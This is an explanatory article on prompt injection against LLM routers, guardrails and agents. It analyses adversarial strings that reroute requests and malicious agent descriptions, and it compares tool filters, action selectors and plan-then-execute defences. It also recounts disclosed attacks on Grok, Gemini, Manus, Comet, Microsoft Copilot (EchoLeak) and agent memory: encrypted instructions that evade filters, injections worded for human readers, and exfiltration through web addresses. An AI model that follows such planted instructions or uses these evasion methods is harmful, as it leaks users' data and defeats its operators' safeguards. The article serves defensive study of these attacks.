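A simple calculation shows how little a short instruction may affect the route. Suppose an embedding is the average of the meanings in a message, weighted by length. Let b be a vector of length 1 for billing, and h a vector of length 1 for the topic of a hidden instruction. The topics are unrelated, so the vectors are at right angles and b · h = 0. If 95% of the message is about billing and 5% is the instruction, then

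m = 0.95b + 0.05h

|m| = √(0.95² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.951

cos(m, b) = 0.95 / 0.951 ≈ 0.999

cos(m, h) = 0.05 / 0.951 ≈ 0.05

The router sees an almost perfect match with billing and sends the whole message there, including the instruction. A longer instruction has more effect, but not quickly:

| Share of the message taken up by the instruction | Cosine with billing | Cosine with the instruction's topic |
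|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A rule that looked for the instruction's topic with a threshold of 0.7 wouldn't match until the instruction filled about half the message.

These numbers depend on several simplifications. Real embedding models let the words in a text affect one another before combining them, so a short passage may count for more or less than its length suggests. The calculation also assumes that unrelated texts have a cosine of exactly zero, which is rarely true, and that the billing text points in exactly the same direction as the route's examples. It also makes the router's task easier by giving the instruction a different topic from the surrounding text. An instruction to issue a refund, hidden in an email about refunds, would hardly change the email's topic.

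The problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because a single vector has to summarise the whole text. Liu and colleagues explain that their topic and jailbreak classifiers use a vector that captures a message's overall meaning and discards details of position. To find personal data, they keep a separate vector for each token because position matters. Position also matters for detecting an injection, which may be one sentence in a long email. The jailbreak classifier should still do better than the calculation suggests, since it is trained to preserve traces of an attack. The detector that compares embeddings with lists of examples has no such training.

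The developer could instead split the email into sentences and score each one. An off-topic instruction would then have its own vector and stand out. But honest customers also go off topic, so the router would need a rule for emails with nine sentences about billing and one about something else. Splitting also doesn't help against an instruction that stays on topic, or one that the agent finds in a web page after the router has chosen a path.

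### Added text that changes the chosen model

Sometimes the attacker does want to change the route. Many companies use routers to save money, by sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. A scoring function S estimates how hard a question x is, and the router compares the score with a threshold τ:

use the expensive model if S(x) ≥ τ, otherwise use the cheap one

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, attacked four open-source routers of this kind. They set each threshold so that about half of all questions would go to the expensive model. They then ran an automated search for short strings of tokens that raised the router's score, and added the same string to every question. When the researchers had full access to the router, the strings moved 73% to 100% of the questions that had been going to the cheap model over to the expensive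 one, depending on the router and the benchmark. Strings developed on one router often worked on others, and the attack also succeeded against commercial routers whose workings the researchers couldn't inspect.

A user might steer the router to get the expensive model's answers at the cheap model's price. On a set of school maths problems, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%. Someone with a grudge could use the same trick to run up a company's bill.

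Shafran and colleagues also tried telling the router that a question was complex, which didn't work well. These routers calculate a score rather than follow instructions, and the strings exploit how that score responds to particular tokens. The attack is therefore not prompt injection in the sense of getting a model to obey, and the strings contain no instructions for a guardrail to detect. Many of the strings are gibberish, so a filter could flag text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. However, the researchers could also make effective strings that looked normal by this measure.

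*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether attackers could manipulate the same four routers to raise costs, lower the quality of answers, or send harmful requests to a model less likely to refuse them. The expensive model was GPT-4o and the cheap one was Mixtral, an older open model.

The easiest attack was to raise costs by steering questions to the expensive model. An attacker who could see the router's scores succeeded more than 85% of the time in most tests. Steering questions to the cheap model was harder, with success rates mostly below 60%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding odd text makes a question look more complex, so the router favours the expensive model. On one router, some strings designed to get the cheap model made the expensive one more likely.

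The attack on safety matters more than these averages suggest, because the two models differed so much in how safely they responded. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of 250 harmful prompts, and Mixtral to 76.0%, so a router that a developer adds to cut costs also affects how often the system refuses a dangerous request. On the most vulnerable router, the attack redirected 92.4% of the harmful prompts that would otherwise have gone to GPT-4o, and the share of all prompts that got a harmful answer rose from 42.8% to 73.4%. On the other three routers, the same attack redirected fewer than 45%.

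Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from Adversa AI, a security company, that a few added words could make the router in OpenAI's GPT-5 send harmful requests to a weaker model. If the report is right, plain language can steer some routers, even though it failed on the four that Shafran and colleagues tested.

### Detecting the added text

Zhang and colleagues built a guardrail called RerouteGuard to stop these attacks before they reach the router. They trained a small model to judge whether two questions are of the same kind, meaning both normal or both altered. The guardrail pairs each new question with four normal questions from the training data and blocks it if more than half of the pairs look mismatched.

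RerouteGuard detected nearly 100% of the attacks, including strings it hadn't seen in training, and took about 0.009 seconds per question. The paper's introduction gives an average false positive rate below 2.5%, while its conclusion gives one below 4%. Hard questions risk being blocked by mistake because they resemble the altered ones in the router's internal representation. The guardrail would have blocked about 4% of a separate set of 11,421 hard but genuine questions.

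Comparing questions in pairs seems important. When Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on single questions instead, it flagged more than 85% of normal questions on two benchmarks that differed from its training data.

General-purpose guardrails were little help. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard flagged most of the altered questions, but also nearly all the normal ones. Taking a majority vote among four routers didn't help either. The attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because strings that worked against one router usually worked against the others.

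RerouteGuard's near-perfect results come from static tests, which used new strings from the same three methods as the training strings. Zhang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks. These never succeeded when the attacker could see only the guardrail's scores, but when the attacker had full access to its internals, the success rate rose to between 26% and 32%, depending on the router. Without a defence, the same attack succeeded at least 86% of the time.

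### Malicious agent descriptions

Routers that read agents' descriptions are also vulnerable to indirect injection. Anyone who can add an agent to the system can write a description that tells the router to choose that agent.

Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linguistic Firewall*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, using a system with four honest agents and one malicious one. They used a prompt injection as the malicious agent's description and made the agent fail every task, so a router had no good reason to choose it. AutoGen's router, which reads agents' descriptions, still chose it in 75.3% of cases on one question benchmark and 67.3% on another.

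They compared it with their own router, ANTAP, which never reads descriptions. Before an agent joins the system, ANTAP tests it on a set of N benchmark questions. The agent scores +1 on a question if it answers correctly without making any unauthorised tool calls, and −1 otherwise. ANTAP then looks for a pattern in which kinds of question each agent handles well. If Q holds the embeddings of the questions and Y holds the agents' scores, it calculates

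W = Y(QQᵀ + λI)⁻¹Q

This is a standard form of linear regression, in which I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the weights in W from growing too large. Each agent gets one row of W. When a request with embedding z arrives, ANTAP computes

s = Wz

and picks the agent with the highest score in s. The malicious agent's description appears nowhere in this calculation, so nothing written there can change the result. ANTAP chose the malicious agent in only 0.2% and 0.4% of cases on the two benchmarks. It was also much faster, taking 27 milliseconds in the standard setup against 428 for the description-reading router.

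Another router that used embeddings instead of descriptions chose the malicious agent in 5.8% and 0.9% of cases. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from ignoring the descriptions, which a developer could do without adopting ANTAP.

The figures for the description-reading router may also be too high, because it ran on a model with only 3 billion parameters and a larger one might resist better. In other experiments in the same paper, which varied the number of agents and the length of their prompts, that router chose the malicious agent in 19% to 35% of cases. Even 19% would be serious in a marketplace where strangers can offer agents. The risk is lower for the online shop, because its own developer writes the descriptions.

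ANTAP still has to read the user's request, which an attacker can alter. Alsheich and colleagues tested this with 176 harmful requests and a group of agents, some of which would refuse and some comply. An attack succeeded if the request went to an agent that complied. An automated search added up to 16 tokens to each request to push its embedding towards the compliant agents.

| Router | Success rate with no added tokens | Success rate with added tokens |
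|---|---|---|
| ANTAP | 54.55% | 55% to 63% |
| The other embedding router | 64.20% | Above 86% with three or more tokens |

ANTAP changed much less under attack, but even without the attack, it sent more than half of the harmful requests to an agent that complied. (The paper's text gives 64.77% for ANTAP with no added tokens, but its results table and the experiment with added tokens both use 54.55%.) The researchers had only 32 harmful requests to set up ANTAP for this test, so more data might help. But the search chose from only about 3,000 words, and a more thorough one might do more damage.

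ANTAP also relies on its benchmark, and Alsheich and colleagues leave attacks on the benchmark's questions and scores out of scope. They did test agents with hidden triggers, which behave normally until a particular phrase appears. When the trigger was present, ANTAP chose these agents at most 2.4% of the time. But half of the questions used to set up ANTAP contained the trigger, an advantage that a real defender is unlikely to have.

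Even without those questions, ANTAP chose the malicious agent less than 5% of the time, because that agent answered only about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with about 71% for the best benign agent. ANTAP would probably have ranked it low even without a trigger. An attacker who supplied a competent agent and kept the trigger out of the benchmark could expect a much better ranking.

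## What does routing prevent if the path is fixed before untrusted content is read?

An attacker can steer the online shop's router because the router reads the attacker's email. Routing is a much stronger defence when the software chooses the path from a trusted user's request, before any stage reads untrusted content.

Suppose an employee of the shop asks an assistant to summarise the morning's complaints, and the software picks a route whose only tool reads email. One complaint contains an injection demanding a refund. Even if the model follows the injection, it has no refund tool to call, and the email can't add one. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) describes the usual alternative, an agent with access to the user's inbox, a booking tool and many other tools the current task doesn't need. A single malicious email can redirect that agent to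 any of them.

The protection depends on ordinary code withholding the tools, because an attacker may still get a model to ignore an instruction not to use them. The user's request and the tools' names and descriptions must also be free of injected text. *SPA* (2026) points out that the model that plans the task usually reads those names and descriptions.

*SPA* separates attacks on control flow, which change what tools an agent calls or in what order, from attacks on data flow, which change the values the agent passes to those tools. An attack on data flow needs no instruction, because if the agent copies an account number from an invoice into a payment, the attacker only has to supply the number. Fixing the path before the agent reads untrusted content protects control flow, but three common designs differ in how much else they protect.

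### AgentDojo's tool filter

The simplest design is the tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues included in AgentDojo. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, the software gives an LLM the user's task and the full list of tools, and asks which ones the task requires. The agent then receives only those tools.

Whatever the agent reads afterwards, it can't call a tool that the filter left out. But the LLM may not have chosen the smallest possible set of tools, and the agent may use the remaining ones in ways the user didn't intend.

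In 2024, the filter cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 47.7% to 7.5%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from an old model and a static test, but the reason for the improvement still applies. Many of the benchmark's user tasks only require reading, while the attacker usually wants the agent to write something, such as an email.

In 17% of the 629 test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. If all the remaining successful attacks fell in this group, the success rate within it was about 44% (7.5 / 17), close to the rate with no defence. The filter would then have given almost no protection in these cases.

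*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini. The filter reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 27.19% to 4.93%, but the reduced rate ranged from 0.71% in travel tasks to 11.11% in banking tasks. This is probably because many banking tasks need the payment tool, which an attacker also needs to steal money.

The filter works poorly when the tools a task needs can't be predicted, for example when one tool's result determines what the agent has to do next. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that in long conversations where the agent keeps its context between tasks, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait for a task that provides the tools the attack needs. Some attacks need no extra tool call, such as a hotel listing that persuades the agent to recommend that hotel.

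### The action-selector pattern

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter design called the action selector. The developer writes a fixed list of actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order or opening the password settings. The model reads the request and picks from the list. The software carries out the action and sends the result straight to the user, so the model never sees it.

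An injection in an order record or web page has no effect on the model, because the model doesn't read either. The user's own message can still influence which action the model chooses, but only among those the developer has approved. If an action takes parameters, a malicious request can influence those too. The pattern also doesn't check the result, so a page containing false information would reach the user unchanged.

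The pattern can match requests using embeddings instead of having an LLM choose. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a furniture shop's chatbot that compares each message with a list of permitted requests. An attacker might manipulate the embedding to get the wrong match, but the developer has presumably checked that every request on the list is safe to carry out. A topic classifier in front of an ordinary agent is weaker, because it makes a single decision about a message with mixed content.

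The drawback is that the chatbot refuses any request that its developer didn't foresee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a fixed menu would remove most of the benefit of using an LLM for an assistant that searches and organises files.

A menu written in advance is also the only one of the three designs that helps much with the shop's public inbox. Each email there is both the request and the untrusted content, so a tool filter or planner would take its instructions from the attacker. The menu still limits what a stranger can trigger. It should offer "open a refund claim for review" instead of "pay a refund", and the software should check that the order belongs to the sender.

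### Plan-then-execute

Many tasks require the model to read a tool's result and use it in a later step. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model first writes a list of tool calls based only on the user's request. The software then holds the agent to that list. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends checking the plan against fixed security rules before any of it runs, and allowing no changes afterwards.

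In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Send an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank for now.

An injection in a calendar invitation can't make the assistant delete a file or send a second email, because neither is in the plan. It can't change the recipient either, since the plan already contains the address. But it can put any text in the body of the email.

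The guarantee covers the choice and order of the tool calls and any values that the plan fixes in advance. It doesn't cover values that the agent fills in later, which can be enough to cause serious harm if the tools are flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant whose plan contains only a search command and a move command. An injection could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

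For the shop's employee, the protection varies with the request:

| Employee's request | Tools on the path | What an injected email can't do | What it may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise this morning's complaints | Read email | Issue a refund or send an email | Distort the summary |
| Email the courier about the late parcels | Read email, send email | Issue a refund | Change the contents, and sometimes the recipient |
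| Refund customers whose parcels were lost | Read email, issue refunds | Send an email | Change who gets a refund, or how much |

In the second row, the tool filter lets the agent send any number of emails to anyone. A plan can limit it to one email, and can fix the recipient if the employee typed the courier's address. If the agent has to look up the address in an old email, an attacker may be able to supply it.

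Stricter plans prevent more legitimate work. An and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. Their system, IPIGuard, writes the plan as a graph of which tool calls depend on the results of others. They tested the fixed plan alone and with two additions. One lets the agent add calls that only read information. The other handles instructions that the agent finds while filling in a missing value. The agent writes a separate call for the instruction, the software simulates carrying it out, and the agent returns to the user's task as though it had already dealt with the instruction.

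| Version | User tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.04% | 27.19% |
| Fixed plan | 52.58% | 3.18% |
| Fixed plan with extra reading | 64.95% | 4.77% |
| Fixed plan with pretended calls | 51.55% | 0.32% |
| Fixed plan with both | 69.07% | 0.64% |

The fixed plan accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks, but it lowered task completion by about 15 percentage points. Allowing extra reading recovered most of that loss. An and colleagues also report 67.01% for the complete system in their main results, so differences of a couple of points mean little. The pretended calls reduced attack success further, but they depend on the model handling the injected instruction separately, which a better attack might prevent.

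An and colleagues consider extra reading harmless, even when an injection causes it. They argue that visiting a website the attacker has named has no real effect, although AgentDojo counts it as a successful attack. Their view seems too generous, because a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list this as one way an injected chatbot can leak a customer's information.

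Some tasks require an agent to follow outside instructions. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that asks the agent to enter a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored all such instructions couldn't finish the task. An and colleagues advise users not to tell an agent to act on whatever it finds in a document. *Learning to Inject* (2026) objects that fixed plans give up the flexibility that makes agents useful. The objection matters more on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that, according to *StepGuard* (2026), emphasises changing plans and helpful third-party instructions.

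### Choosing a model instead of removing a tool

A router can also decide in advance which model will do the work. Every model gets the same tools, and the injection reaches whichever one the router picks. The hope is that different models resist different attacks.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, calculated the most that this could achieve on AgentDojo. They used recordings in which several configurations, each a model with or without an added defence, faced the same scenarios. A perfect router would send each scenario to a configuration that resists the attack, if there is one. Let h(i, x) be 1 if the attack succeeds against configuration i in scenario x, and 0 if it fails. The perfect router's advantage over the best single configuration is

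min over i of [average over x of h(i, x)] − average over x of [min over i of h(i, x)]

Five configurations were tested against the benchmark's standard attack in all 949 scenarios. The attack succeeded against the best configuration in 20 scenarios (2.11%). In 5 scenarios (0.53%) it succeeded against all five, so no choice of configuration would have helped. A perfect router would therefore have prevented the other 15 successes, a reduction of 1.58 percentage points. A developer who has to choose a single configuration without seeing the test results does slightly worse, which raises the perfect router's advantage to 1.80 points. From these figures, Bhatti and Vaddina conclude that such a router removes at most two points of harm.

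A real router would achieve less than the perfect one because it has to choose a path from the user's request alone, without the perfect router's information about how every scenario will turn out. The same request may later run into several different injections.

The limit doesn't apply when routing removes tools. A different model may be less likely to follow an injected instruction to issue a refund, but an agent without a refund tool can't issue one even if it tries.

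The two-point reduction in harm is also measured against the best single configuration. Switching from an undefended GPT-4o to a safer model would reduce harm by far more than two points, but a developer can do that once, without a router.

AgentDojo is also nearly saturated, so few successful attacks are left to prevent. In a larger comparison of 28 configurations, the attack succeeded against the best one in one of 478 scenarios (0.21%). Bhatti and Vaddina conclude from the benchmark that routing is unnecessary when one model dominates, but it can't measure what routing would achieve among models with different weaknesses.

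When Bhatti and Vaddina removed the dominant configurations from the comparison, the possible gain rose to 5.02 points. An actual router reduced harm by 2.88 points, but the agents completed fewer of the users' tasks. Bhatti and Vaddina don't treat this as evidence that routing works, because they used the test results to decide which configurations to remove. Most of their AgentDojo figures cover only one family of attacks. The task-related injections that Gong and colleagues tested succeeded much more often against recent models, so a router might have more room to help against those.

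### The false floor

The paper's title refers to a problem in how researchers judge these routers. They usually compare a router with the best single model, and at least one major benchmark picks that model using the test results. A developer has to choose a model before seeing any results, so the comparison sets a standard nobody could meet in practice.

Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect on a set of 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. They trained the routers on some categories of request and tested them on others. For a choice between two models, the average rates of harmful answers were:

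| Choice | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Single model chosen using the test results | 18.73% |
| Router | 22.28% |
| Single model chosen using the training data | 22.99% |

The router scores lower than a model chosen with hindsight, but slightly higher than one a developer could have chosen in advance. Choosing with hindsight gives an advantage of 4.26 points in this test. That advantage shrank to 0.26 points when the researchers split the requests at random, so that the test categories also appeared in training. On AgentDojo, the advantage was 0.3 to 0.4 points with random splits and about 2.8 points when they held out a whole application, such as the bank.

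The router's small win is not strong support for routing either, because after tuning it usually sent every request to the same model, and nearly all of its gain came from choosing that model well. Routing did better with random splits, where it beat even the model chosen with hindsight. Routing may therefore be worthwhile for a service that keeps receiving familiar kinds of request, but handling new kinds of attack is a large part of why a service would want a safety router.

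The size of the effect varies a lot. Only three of seven safety datasets met the test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. The advantage of hindsight in choosing among all 44 HELM models was 11.3 points when a response counted as harmful if either of two LLM judges flagged it. It was 1.2 points when one of those judges was used alone.

### Relying on the model to notice

If a router chooses a model before the injection arrives, whether the attack succeeds depends on that model. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore examined whether models notice injections, using recordings of attacks hidden in skill files (documents that tell an agent how to do a certain kind of job). In 1,342 runs without a defence, the attack succeeded 0.37% of the time when the agent remarked on the injected content and 63.09% of the time when it didn't.

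Bhatti and Vaddina tested how reliable the agent's silence would be as a signal for a defence to step in. They simulated an attacker who knows which model is running, using half of the recorded runs to choose among published attack templates and the other half to measure the result. The share of runs in which GPT-5.4 recognised the injection, according to an LLM judge, fell from 22.6% to 3.0%. Checking the agent's output against a fixed word list, without the judge, showed a similar drop.

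Of the five models, only GPT-5.4's rate fell. Of the other four, three flagged nothing under either the standard template or the attacker's choice, and the standard template was already the best one for evading the fourth. The attacker only selected from three to six existing templates, so an attacker who optimised new ones might do better. On the other hand, the test runs repeated the same attacks instead of introducing new tasks. The measure also covers only what the model wrote, and a model might detect an injection without mentioning it.

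Attacks that the models recognised less often didn't reliably cause more harm. Across the five models, the targeted attacker's success rate was 10.35 points higher than with a fixed template, but the difference was only 1.31 points in one comparison that matched the runs more closely. Bhatti and Vaddina also used the recordings to estimate what would happen if a second model took over whenever the first failed to flag an attack. The result depended mostly on the second model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the possible replacements, the attacker's choice of template lowered the estimated harm, because Sonnet was vulnerable to the standard template but resisted the others. When Sonnet was excluded, the same attacker raised the estimated harm.

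### Four policies with no recorded successes

The recordings also included four policies on the agent's actions: asking the user for confirmation, denying network access, auditing code and reviewing the plan a second time. The judge found no successful attacks under any of them in one shared set of 130 episodes.

This is weaker evidence than it appears. For 30 of the episodes, the recordings include no undefended runs for comparison, and for another 30 the attack never succeeded even without a defence. Only 10 episodes remained informative when Bhatti and Vaddina matched the runs strictly by model, template, run number and sandbox setting. Zero successes in 10 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 30.8%.

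It is also unclear whether any code enforced the policies. The released files contain no program that does so, and none of the defended episodes shows any sign of software blocking an action. In 86 of the 520 defended episodes (130 for each policy), the agent's output or the judge's explanation used the policy's language. The agents also flagged attacks much more often under the policies, in 50.0% to 99.2% of episodes compared with 15.3% in matched undefended ones. The models may have read the policy and declined to act, in which case the zeros depend on the models recognising attacks, which GPT-5.4 did less often against the targeted attacker. Bhatti and Vaddina recommend enforcing such policies outside the agent's context, but they didn't test that design.

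## Why do later stages obey instructions that earlier checks let through?

A semantic guardrail checks only the text it receives. By the time an agent acts, other stages may have shortened that text, decoded it, stored it or combined it with other text. The agent often has no record of who wrote the text. An instruction can therefore pass a check at one stage and take effect at a later one, even when every component works as intended.

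### From the email to the refund

Suppose the email about the late parcel also asks for a refund, and its injected passage addresses a member of staff instead of the shop's software. The passage claims that the company has agreed to refund an earlier order, which never existed. It contains no attack vocabulary and doesn't mention an AI, so the guardrail at the inbox lets it through.

| Stage | What it receives | What it passes on | How the next stage treats that |
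|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail at the inbox | The email and the sender's address | The same email, approved | As safe to read |
| Router | The approved email | The email with the label "refunds" | As a genuine refund case |
| Reader | The labelled email | A two-sentence summary | As an accurate account of the case |
| Ticket system | The summary | A record under the shop's own headings | As the shop's own information |
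| Agent | The ticket | A call to the refund tool | As an authorised payment |

The important change happens when the reader summarises the email, which contains a stranger's claim that someone agreed to a refund. A good summary would read "the customer claims that a refund was agreed". But because a summariser is meant to shorten text, it might easily write "parcel late; refund on earlier order agreed", which omits the only sign of where the claim came from.

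A second guardrail on the ticket would now receive two ordinary sentences, neither of which is an instruction. The agent would pay the claim because its task is to deal with the ticket. To catch the problem, the guardrail would need the original email, or a source label that the software had kept with the text. The rewriting may also make the claim more persuasive to the agent, since Ye and colleagues found that models respond more to a text's style than to the tag that marks its role.

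People have the same difficulty with altered summaries. ReversingLabs reports a laboratory test in which researchers at the security company Forcepoint hid an injection in an email and had an LLM summarise it. The summary contained invented data and left out facts, but nothing in it would have alerted a reader. The LLM had no guardrail, so the test is evidence about what readers can notice but only weak evidence about commercial products with filters.

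The shop's ticket is an example of a time-of-check gap, a difference between the text a guardrail inspected and the text a later stage acts on. The name comes from an old type of software bug, in which a program checks that a file is safe and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. In an LLM pipeline, the attacker doesn't have to swap anything, because the pipeline itself rewrites the text. (It is a separate problem when a guardrail and a model interpret the same characters differently.)

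The gap commonly opens in five ways besides summarising. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on commercial products using each one, but none of the accounts below reports a real victim.

### Content decoded or decrypted after the check

xAI's chatbot Grok can open web pages and run small programs. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains an encrypted instruction. A filter scanning the page would find only unreadable characters where the instruction is, even though the page also supplies the key. Grok decrypted the instruction with its own code tool and followed it. Without warning the user or needing a click, it opened a web address on the attacker's server that contained the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation.

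Encryption hides an instruction from a guardrail better than a simple encoding such as base64 does. Many models can decode base64 without help, so a guardrail built on an LLM might decode it too. Decrypting strongly encrypted text requires running a program, and content filters don't run programs on the text they inspect.

The decrypted instruction then reached Grok as the output of a program it had just run, with no sign that it came from a stranger's web page. Adversa AI argues that models treat such output as more trustworthy than the same words on a web page. This is plausible, but the company reports no experiment comparing the two.

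Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report without saying when it would fix the problem, and the attack still worked on 19 August, the day before publication.

Adversa AI used the same idea against Google's Gemini, but to obtain prohibited material rather than to steal data. In this direct attack, the user typed the encrypted text. Gemini decrypted it, produced material about weapons that it normally refuses to write, and encrypted its answer, so the filter on its output had only ciphertext to inspect. Adversa AI didn't report the attack to Google, whose disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks. The success rate had fallen sharply by August, but Adversa AI couldn't tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

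The Grok attack's method of stealing data wouldn't work on Gemini because Gemini's code tool can't reach outside websites, according to The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions*. That restriction applies whether or not a filter recognises the instruction.

Salt Labs, a security research group, found a related weakness in Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers first sent an email with an ordinary hidden instruction, which Manus recognised as malicious and reported to the user. But they noticed that Manus had apparently started to follow the instruction before a security mechanism interrupted it.

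The researchers then hid a small program in an email, using an unusual encoding. Manus tried to decode the email and in doing so ran the program on its server. It warned the user only afterwards. The program was harmless and the researchers took no data, but they showed that a stranger's email could run code inside the agent's working environment. They disclosed the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and say the attack no longer works.

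A second check would help more with Grok than with Manus. Grok's decrypted instruction existed in plain text before Grok acted on it, so a guardrail on the code tool's output could have inspected it, though it could still miss an instruction worded as a routine step. With Manus, decoding the content was the harmful act, so a check on the decoded result would have come too late. The check would have to evaluate the program in its obscure form, before it ran.

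Blocking everything encoded would cause too many false alarms, since developers and businesses routinely encode and encrypt data. Adversa AI recommends reviewing, but never automatically blocking, encrypted text that comes with instructions to decrypt it. It also says its own commercial product stopped the Grok attack against a coding agent as soon as the plain text appeared, though nobody independent seems to have checked this.

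### Fragments joined later

An attacker can also split an attack across several texts. One email to the shop might say that another customer's order belongs to the sender. A second, a few days later, might ask for any refunds the sender is owed. Both look ordinary, so a guardrail that checks them one at a time will probably let both through. If the reader combines them in a single ticket, that ticket contains a claim to a refund on the other customer's order.

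The same thing can happen within one email if the guardrail scores each sentence separately, because the meaning of an instruction may depend on several sentences.

The closest real example comes from an audit of Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an attack that used two web pages. One contained a fake request from the user, which said that the agent had permission to share personal information with the site. The other relied on that permission. The agent went to the user's Gmail account, collected the contents of the emails and sent them to an address the auditors controlled. Perplexity commissioned the audit, and its security lead says the company closed the gaps before launching the browser.

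These fragments were not entirely harmless on their own, because a page that imitates a user's request is suspicious and a good guardrail might have flagged it. Still, the audit shows that an agent may combine text from two pages and act on the result, which a check on either page alone can't fully anticipate.

A second check could examine the complete instruction if some stage writes down the joined text. In the shop, the ticket contains that text. In a browser agent, the text from the two pages may be combined only in the model's context, among everything else the agent has read. The guardrail would then have to examine the whole context at every step, which takes more computation and makes a short instruction harder to detect.

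Even checking the whole combined ticket wouldn't solve the shop's problem, because it looks like an ordinary refund claim from a customer with two orders. The ticket's meaning doesn't show that one of the orders belongs to someone else, but a program could find that out by looking up the order number.

### Text retrieved in a later session

Some text passes a check long before a model uses it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, answers an employee's question by searching the company's emails, files and chats for relevant passages and adding them to the model's context. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An email from outside the company may sit in a mailbox for weeks before a question leads Copilot to retrieve it.

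Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the security research team Aim Labs got an email past Microsoft's classifiers for indirect injection by wording it as if its instructions were for the human recipient. When the user later asked Copilot about a topic the email covered, Copilot retrieved the email, which led the model to put private data in a web address that the user's browser opened automatically.

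The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the chat history and any company documents that Copilot had retrieved. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), the attack also got past other safeguards, including Copilot's removal of outside links and a browser rule that limits which sites a page may contact. It got around the browser rule by sending the data through a Microsoft domain that the rule allowed.

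The classifiers mislabelled a malicious email, but the email also became more dangerous after they inspected it, even though its text did not change. Its sender was an outsider with no access to the company's files. Once the email was in Copilot's context alongside those files, it could direct the model to them. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because untrusted text made the model use data that the text's author had no right to see.

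A second check at retrieval could use the user's question, which the inbox classifiers did not have. If an employee asks about parental leave, a passage about collecting confidential data is clearly out of place. The check would be less useful if the malicious instruction fitted the question, for example if the employee had asked for a summary of confidential data.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected, and the *EchoLeak* case study notes that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

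The researchers' accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a Q&A on the team's website, says that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. If that setting worked as described, a simple rule about the sender would have stopped an email that the classifiers let through.

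### Instructions that persist in an agent's memory

Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes that they write in one session and read in another. An injection that gets into the memory can affect work unrelated to the email or page it came from. Because the agent wrote the note itself, there may be little sign by then that the instruction in it came from a stranger.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) separates such an attack into two steps. Let W be the share of attacks that leave the attacker's instruction in memory, and R the share of those stored instructions that influence the agent's response in a later session. Then

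share of attacks that influence a later session = W × R

If 90 out of 100 malicious emails leave a note in the memory of the shop's agent, and 30 of those notes affect a later ticket, then W is 90%, R is 33% and the overall rate is 30%. The paper calls W the attack success rate, although it only measures whether a note was stored. Comparing memory studies therefore requires checking which of these rates each study reports.

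The first step, planting a false memory, can be very easy. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested whether hidden text could do this in assistants that people already use. The attack succeeded in 24 of 25 cases each with ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 with Kimi-K2.6. With only 25 cases per assistant, the 95% confidence interval for a result of 24 extends down to about 80%, which would still be a high success rate.

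A planted memory's later effect depends mostly on what the user asks. The study measured planting, retrieval and use together as one end-to-end rate, for a single attack and with a separate program managing the memory. It distinguished memories meant to change the model's answers from those meant to change an agent's actions.

| Purpose of the planted memory | Success when the later request was related | Success when it was unrelated |
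|---|---|---|
| Change the model's answers | 41.0% to 73.9% | 0.0% to 1.0% |
| Change an agent's actions | 3.0% to 66.0% | 0.0% to 5.0% |

The low rates for unrelated requests offer limited reassurance, because the attacker chooses the subject of the memory. A false note about refunds only has to come up when the shop's agent handles a refund, which is also when the agent has reason to use the refund tool. *Hidden in Memory* adds that a model can act on a planted memory while appearing to do just what the user asked.

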